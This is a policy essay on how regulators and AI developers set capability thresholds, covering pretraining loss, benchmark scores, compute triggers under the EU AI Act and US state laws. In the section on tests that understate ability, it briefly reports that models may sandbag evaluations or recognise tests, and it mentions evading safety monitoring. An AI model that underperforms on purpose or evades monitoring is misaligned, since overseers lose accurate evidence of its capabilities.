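Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily meet the doubling test for automated research, which requires doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much compute and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. Anthropic also admits that it can't yet give much detail about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

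OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines two levels in each category. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took precautions. The company uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

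OpenAI made its first Critical designation in 2026, for a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, citing expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, after more tests. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

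The threshold did lead to action, but OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the framework's 2025 version. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

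A hazard test does not measure breadth, so it is suitable for specialised systems, which a breadth threshold tends to miss. However, it covers only the hazards someone has listed. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no threshold for persuasion because the company handles that risk through other policies, so a very persuasive model could be below every threshold in the framework.

### One overall score

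The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. One condition for that classification is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest how to test for them:

1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks. Their suggestions cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering.
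2. Collect the scores of many models, and use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captures the differences between them.
3. Calculate each new model's weighted score.
4. Compare it with the score of a reference model. A model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

Their worked example uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models, with GPT-4o as the reference. Developers run most such benchmarks anyway, so the method requires little extra testing. It also measures a distilled model by its performance, however little compute its own training used. In the Joint Research Centre's generality study, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model had a higher average score than GPT-4o, so a similar set of benchmarks might well put it above the threshold.

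An average can hide large differences between abilities. If all four benchmarks had equal weight, a model that scored 70 on each would tie with one that scored 95, 95, 80 and 10. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose a shortcut under which a model that does poorly on an individual benchmark doesn't count as having high-impact capabilities and can skip the remaining tests. The second model might then avoid the extra duties because of its score of 10, even though it beat the first on the other three benchmarks. Choosing different benchmarks helps only if they cover the danger in question. Hobbhahn and colleagues note, for example, that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

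Choosing the reference model is also difficult. If it remains GPT-4o, more models will cross the threshold every year, including many far behind the leading ones. If it is updated to match the leading models, as the legal definition seems to require, a model could be exempt from duties that applied to an equally capable model two years earlier, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning harm. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority.

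Any fixed set of benchmarks also becomes less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedure every six months.

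METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that isn't capped at 100%. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and plots how often a model succeeds against how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is similar to an ADeLe ability score, but it measures difficulty in hours of human work. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, in less than ten months. A threshold that a regulator revised every six months would also quickly become outdated, because time horizons would roughly triple between revisions.

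Lawmakers can interpret hours of work more easily than a weighted sum of benchmark scores. But longer tasks tend to require more expertise as well as more time, so a longer time horizon may reflect better programming or more knowledge of machine learning as much as an ability to keep working. A longer horizon also provides little evidence of breadth, since the tasks cover a narrow range of subjects.

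### What pretraining loss measures

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To measure its loss, a developer gives it text that wasn't in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th token. Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If that probability is always one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

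Loss has several advantages as a basis for limits. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to write test questions or mark answers. It falls smoothly as models grow, so developers can forecast it from smaller training runs. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in training methods.

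### The exchange of late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they understand their models' behaviour well enough and have better tools for monitoring it. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

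Pachocki also published OpenAI's own loss figures, a kind of data that companies usually keep secret. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

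The same figures show that loss can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious problem for anyone setting a limit, because a developer may be able to forecast that its next model will have a loss of 0.70 without knowing what that model could do.

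On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and that these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither this proposal nor Pachocki's provides for outside checks.

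Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes Pachocki's data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs. Kaplan compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal (2026) describes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

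| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

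Anthropic built its version of the index mostly from internal benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral measure. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain, and users noticed the difference too. Loss is still relevant. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, which fits Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

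Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to give developers a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, adds that developers could shift the figure by changing the training or the format of the test. To cheat a limit on loss, they would make a model look worse at prediction than it is. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher who has tested the idea on open models, gives the extreme example of a model that can never output the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

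Kaplan would instead track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. These measures would reflect the danger more directly, but they would lack the simplicity that made loss attractive.

### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov's estimate appears in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026). He studied 19 models whose parameters anyone can download and which reason step by step before answering. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a simple equation to their scores on the public version of the capabilities index:

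$$\text{score} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss before its later training, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and $t$ is the release date. The coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ are estimated from the data. $c$ is the rate at which scores rise when loss stays the same, which Ivanov estimates at 6.9 points a year. The best open models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so $c$ is 52% of that rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

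If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. The delay might be worthwhile, but the limit couldn't hold capability below a dangerous level for long.

The estimate rests on only nineteen models, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his computer. He isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially once a limit has pushed their developers to put all their effort into later training. Kaplan's figures suggest that progress at fixed loss can sometimes be much faster. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took about a year, although it was measured on a different version of the index. Ivanov's sample includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with the switch to reasoning.

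### Loss depends on the text

A loss figure is an average over text the developer chose. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its figures provide little direct evidence about chemistry or persuasion. One critic suggested that the recent acceleration might partly reflect a greater emphasis on code in training. Ivanov's results count against this for open models, because he measured loss separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, and got much the same result each time. Models that predict one kind of text well usually predict the others well too, though the correlations between individual datasets were weaker.

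A strong correlation among ordinary language models doesn't help a regulator find an unusual one. If 1% of the text in a broad sample is about virology, a model that cut its loss on that part from 1.0 to 0.5 would improve its overall loss by only 0.005. OpenAI's models improved by that much about every three months, even during the slow period. A regulator could measure loss on virology texts alone, but predicting such texts well is different from being able to help someone in a laboratory.

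### When the results arrive

Loss is the only one of these measures that developers can forecast with much confidence before training begins. They can also track it during the training run, and could stop the run if it neared a limit. Hazard tests, overall scores and tests of breadth all need a model that is at least close to finished. OpenAI had already built Astra when it decided that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in the model. A threshold that controls release can still work at that point, but it comes too late to prevent theft of the model or its misuse inside the company.

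Anthropic has tried to deal with this by applying its threshold for automated research if it either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this rule. In a securities filing on 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 9 November, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones.

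Deciding early makes the decision harder to check. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. That assessment could draw on existing data, whereas the November decision relied on forecasts, some of which are not public. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

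### Tests that understate ability

A model that passes a test for a dangerous skill without cheating has the skill, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers didn't elicit it. OpenAI tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings, and a test of dangerous abilities could be just as sensitive to its setup.

Testers can reduce this problem by trying as hard as an attacker would. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. This result is much more reassuring than finding that the ordinary model fell short of that level, although an attacker might later find a better training method.

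Developers may also want a low score, because scoring above a threshold would give them extra duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Hobbhahn and colleagues include countermeasures in their proposal. The model itself might also sandbag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

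Tests are also usually shorter than real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its standard tests had missed. These were problems of behaviour, not hidden skills, but such tests could just as easily miss an ability that appears only after days of work.

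The safest response is to require evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than evidence that it has one. OpenAI did this in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability instead of waiting for proof. This approach causes more false alarms, which are acceptable for a trigger but disruptive for a threshold that halts work.

### The five test cases

This table assumes that the overall score uses GPT-4o as its reference and that the limit on loss is near the level of the newest models:

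| System | Hazard tests | Overall score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | Below | Below | Not measurable, since it doesn't predict text |
| Large model of biological sequences | Possibly above in biology | Below | Below if measured on code or prose; not comparable if measured on DNA |
| Cheap assistant for easy tasks | Below | Below | Below |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Depends on the hazard | Possibly above | Below |
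| Frontier language model | Above in at least one category | Above | Above |

Here "below" means that the system escapes the threshold, although its loss is then higher than the limit.

All three measures exempt both the chess engine and the assistant, which neither breadth nor efficiency did. The measures differ on the biological model, which would score close to zero on tests of mathematics and programming. Only a test of what biologists could do with it would reveal any danger, and a developer that thinks of its product as a research tool may not run that test.

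Distilled models are the biggest problem for a threshold based on loss. Distillation can make a small model much more capable even if it predicts text only moderately well, but distillation done after pretraining doesn't change the model's official loss figure.

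## What this means for training-compute triggers

Distillation also weakens thresholds based on training compute. The European Union and several American states have still built their rules on training compute, largely because developers know the figure before they have a model to test. European law uses it to judge both whether a model is general and whether it is among the most capable. Compute is a fair guide to capability among language models of the same period, but using it to judge generality requires a long list of exceptions.

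### Two lines in European law

The AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it has "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into many products. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, has to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, gives a rule of thumb that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels.

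Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that providers can easily estimate. It singles out language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

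The parameter count and the compute test can give different results for the same model. The Commission estimated that eight widely used small models each took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took only $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so it is general under the recital but not under the compute test. Another has only 600 million parameters, short of the recital's one billion, but is general under the compute test because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

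The Commission first proposed $10^{22}$ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. It raised the figure because its example models below $10^{23}$ came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it didn't consider representative of the developers the Act should cover. That is a sensible reason to raise a legal threshold, but it is unrelated to how general those models were.

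The Commission's own examples show how much work the exceptions do:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the compute test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of internet text | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Trained on text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | $10^{22}$ FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes, because it produces text | No, if it can only transcribe |
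| Makes music from written prompts | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes, because it sings lyrics | No, if it can only make music |
| Plays chess or video games | $10^{24}$ FLOP | No | No |
| Models the weather | $10^{24}$ FLOP | No | No |

The transcription model exceeds the compute figure tenfold, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one kind of task. Conversely, a model below $10^{23}$ FLOP is general-purpose if it is general and competent at many tasks. Providers therefore still have to assess how broad their model is. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may consider benchmarks in future, in which case scores like those in the Joint Research Centre study could be useful.

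The higher threshold, $10^{25}$ FLOP, is for capability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, they will often have to notify the Commission before training begins.

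A provider can try to rebut the presumption by using benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, since a capable model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capability to change as models improve.

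The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below $10^{25}$ FLOP, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the amount and quality of data, and the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
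- its reach, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of registered end users

The annex already includes scale, breadth, capability and reach, but gives them no weights. Its main gap is narrow models, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Training Evo 2 took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well above the lower threshold, but the model generates DNA rather than language or pictures, so it looks more like the weather model than the chatbot. The annex's mention of biological sequences would not apply to Evo 2 unless the Commission decided that its many genomic tasks made it general.

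### What goes into the count

For the higher threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't count safety testing, failed experiments or the research that led to a better training method. Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model slightly over the threshold. This margin of error matters little compared with the uncertainty about how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be.

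The most important exclusion is the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Suppose a developer trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens and then distils a much larger model into it. At six operations per parameter per token, the small model's initial training took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The compute used to generate the larger model's answers also counts if the developer keeps them private, but the compute used to train the larger model does not. The small model is general-purpose but probably remains well below the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, even if it outperforms models above that threshold.

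Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach that level. The largest ordinary case of fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of took about 14% as much compute as pre-training. Post-training adds a lot of capability with little compute, so someone could change a model a great deal without taking on any new duties as a provider.

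Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training and because recalculating the total after every small update would be a burden. The Commission's approach, which also counts later training, is now the better one, because developers get more of their gains from later training than they used to and the original provider has to keep only one running total.

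### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mostly delays and simplifies the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in regulated products. It does not change the definition of a general-purpose model, the $10^{25}$ presumption or Annex XIII. It also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

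The Commission can change the $10^{25}$ figure through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. The Act requires it to update the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure, partly to reduce the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated as of 27 July, still has $10^{25}$.

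The number has mattered more in practice since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### American rules

American states have set their compute threshold ten times higher and added a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model has to be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so generality is part of the definition, but the law sets no numerical threshold for it. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but only those with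 annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets similar duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

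No public federal threshold exists to compare with these. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders can't tell whether it selects models by compute, capability or something else.

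| Rule | Where the line is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About $10^{23}$ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | In force |
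| New York RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations and revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US federal testing framework | Unpublished | Voluntary |

An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but set the threshold at $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biological threshold about twentyfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

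### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a training-compute threshold as a filter to identify models that might be dangerous and to make their developers put enough resources into finding out whether they are. Precautionary safeguards could also start at this threshold, provided that developers may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

Developers can estimate training compute before they train a model, unlike its capability test results or number of users. Compute also tracks cost, so compute triggers apply mainly to developers who can afford to comply. A developer who stays under the threshold by training for less time generally gets a less capable model, which is still the result the regulator wanted.

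*Beyond Training* judges that Erben and colleagues make the most detailed technical case for the European threshold. They set out how to define, measure and update cumulative training compute under the AI Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. They leave open the question of enforcing rules on inference.

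Outsiders can verify compute in principle, but only partly in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, US and UK regimes have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

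The existing records are probably good enough for domestic rules, because a large company that lied about its training compute would have to hide the lie from its cloud provider, its auditors and many of its own engineers. A treaty between rival governments would need much stronger evidence.

### The case against

Computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that they depend on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence doesn't support, and that they don't account for what happens when people use a model. The relationship changes partly because training methods keep getting more efficient, so the same capability takes less compute each year.

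Reusing existing models weakens the relationship further. A developer can gain a lot of capability by adding a little training to somebody else's model, and a rule that counts only the added training will treat the result as a small model. New York's legislature tried to address one form of this. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

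Inference compute creates a different kind of gap, because using more of it requires no additional training. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ if it can compute for much longer over each answer. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, the same capability could fall on either side of the European threshold depending on how people run the model.

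The same amount of training compute also carries different risks in different fields. A chess program trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP is harmless, while a model of DNA trained with the same amount may deserve close attention. The two thresholds in Executive Order 14110 were set a thousandfold apart to allow for this, but separate thresholds help only with fields that lawmakers have anticipated.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared at the governor's request, regards training compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold, but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes.

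Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents the existing rules, which mostly use compute to choose which models to examine, not to judge how dangerous they are. This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms but a much weaker one to complaints about misses, because nobody tests a model that falls below the compute threshold.

### Revising the number

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold regularly, but whether it should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to track. Heim and Koessler estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at $10^{25}$ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would have to rise to about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ by December 2026 to keep its position relative to the largest models. A threshold meant to track a fixed capability would have to fall. Even if the compute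 required for that capability shrinks only threefold a year, the threshold would be about $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the same date.

These two figures differ by a factor of more than 300, so the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. Someone worried that a model could help make a known type of weapon should want it lowered. Heim and Koessler also see reason to raise a threshold if society learns to defend itself or if testers find that models of a certain size are safe.

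A regulator could use both a low threshold that is revised downwards and a high one that is revised upwards. The low threshold would require developers only to report that a model exists and give its basic test results, while the high one would require audits and detailed risk assessments. The low threshold would eventually cover many small developers, so its requirements would have to stay very light.

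In Europe, the Commission's reluctance to choose a figure has delayed revision of the threshold for longer than the formal procedure would. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a new figure, and at the fourfold annual rate the largest training runs grow by only about 40% in that time. California has made revision more routine by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, every year from 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

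### Capability tests after the filter

To some extent, European law already uses compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. Providers of models above the compute threshold must evaluate them and can use the results to contest their classification.

Better tests can reduce false alarms among the models that a compute threshold selects, but only a lower threshold can reduce the number of dangerous models it misses. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. A high threshold might select 50 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Even perfect tests would then leave 5 dangerous models unexamined. A lower threshold might select 200 models, including 19 of the dangerous ones, but would require about four times as much testing.

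Regulators should lower the training-compute trigger as tests become cheaper. Reporting results on general benchmarks costs developers almost nothing. A serious test of whether a model helps novices with biology takes people, time and money, so a regulator could reserve it for models that do well on the cheaper tests.

### A second test for breadth

A test of breadth would be most useful at the lower European threshold, which is meant to identify general models. A provider could report results on a published set of tasks instead of arguing over whether its model falls under an exception. The transcription model would fail, while a small but versatile model would pass regardless of its training compute.

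Breadth is less useful as a criterion at the higher compute threshold. Requiring it there in addition to compute would exempt narrower models, including dangerous biological ones. Breadth would work better as one of several grounds for designation, which is roughly how Annex XIII treats the number of tasks a model can do.

Until a model is ready to test, the $10^{23}$ figure would still be useful as an early estimate that a later result could overrule.

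### Rules for developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing the main duties on companies rather than on individual models. The trigger could be high annual spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion. They argue that many of the risks come from a company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and how it uses models it never releases.

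A trigger based on a company's spending on AI research would fix several of the problems with counting operations. A company that spends billions on AI would have the same duties whether it trained one enormous model, distilled ten small ones or focused on reasoning at the time of use. Lawmakers wouldn't have to predict which technique comes next. Companies also already keep accounts that auditors check, although people could argue about which spending counts as AI research.

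A company's spending on AI is a better trigger than its revenue. A new laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors, have nothing to sell for two years, and stay below California's revenue threshold throughout, even if it trained one of the most capable models in the world. The *California Report* raises concerns about developer-level thresholds in general, because a small company can build a powerful model. That objection applies more to thresholds based on headcount or revenue than to those based on AI spending.

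The objection still applies in part to a trigger based on spending. A small team that adapts a freely available model may spend very little, so a rule aimed at the largest companies would miss it. The rule also wouldn't identify which of a company's models to test. It is better suited to company-wide duties, such as security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, than to decisions about releasing a particular model.

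California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on large companies with large models. This spares small laboratories and big firms that only dabble in AI, but it also exempts any dangerous model that fails either test. Applying the duties when either test is met would cover more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. Reporting basic facts is a small burden even when it is unnecessary, so meeting either test should be enough to require it. Requiring both makes more sense for audits, which are expensive.

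### Rules for inference

A rule on inference would first have to specify whether it counts compute per answer or total compute. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 32-billion-parameter model uses about $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP on an answer of 10,000 tokens. If it works through a thousand attempts of that length before answering, it uses $6.4 \times 10^{17}$. If a million people each ask one question and the model makes a single attempt at each, the total is $6.4 \times 10^{20}$. Compute per answer gives some indication of how much capability a user is getting out of the model, while total compute mostly reflects how popular the model is.

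A per-answer limit would be hard to enforce because a user can split a task into many requests. The figure would be more practical for testing. Rules could require evaluators to give a model at least as much computation as a determined user could afford, and to report how its results improve as that amount increases. The model would still trigger the duty, but the tests would no longer understate what heavy use can achieve.

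Another approach is to monitor large computing facilities. Executive Order 14110 also covered computing clusters with very fast internal networks and a capacity of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, the rated speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. A rule at this level would identify who could train a huge model or run thousands of copies of one, but it would miss someone running a distilled model, which needs only a few chips.

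*Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use models, such as identity checks on customers. It finds that fifteen rely on technology that major companies already use in production. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. They also assume a cooperative company. None of the twenty would be adequate against a government determined to get around it, and most become ineffective when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

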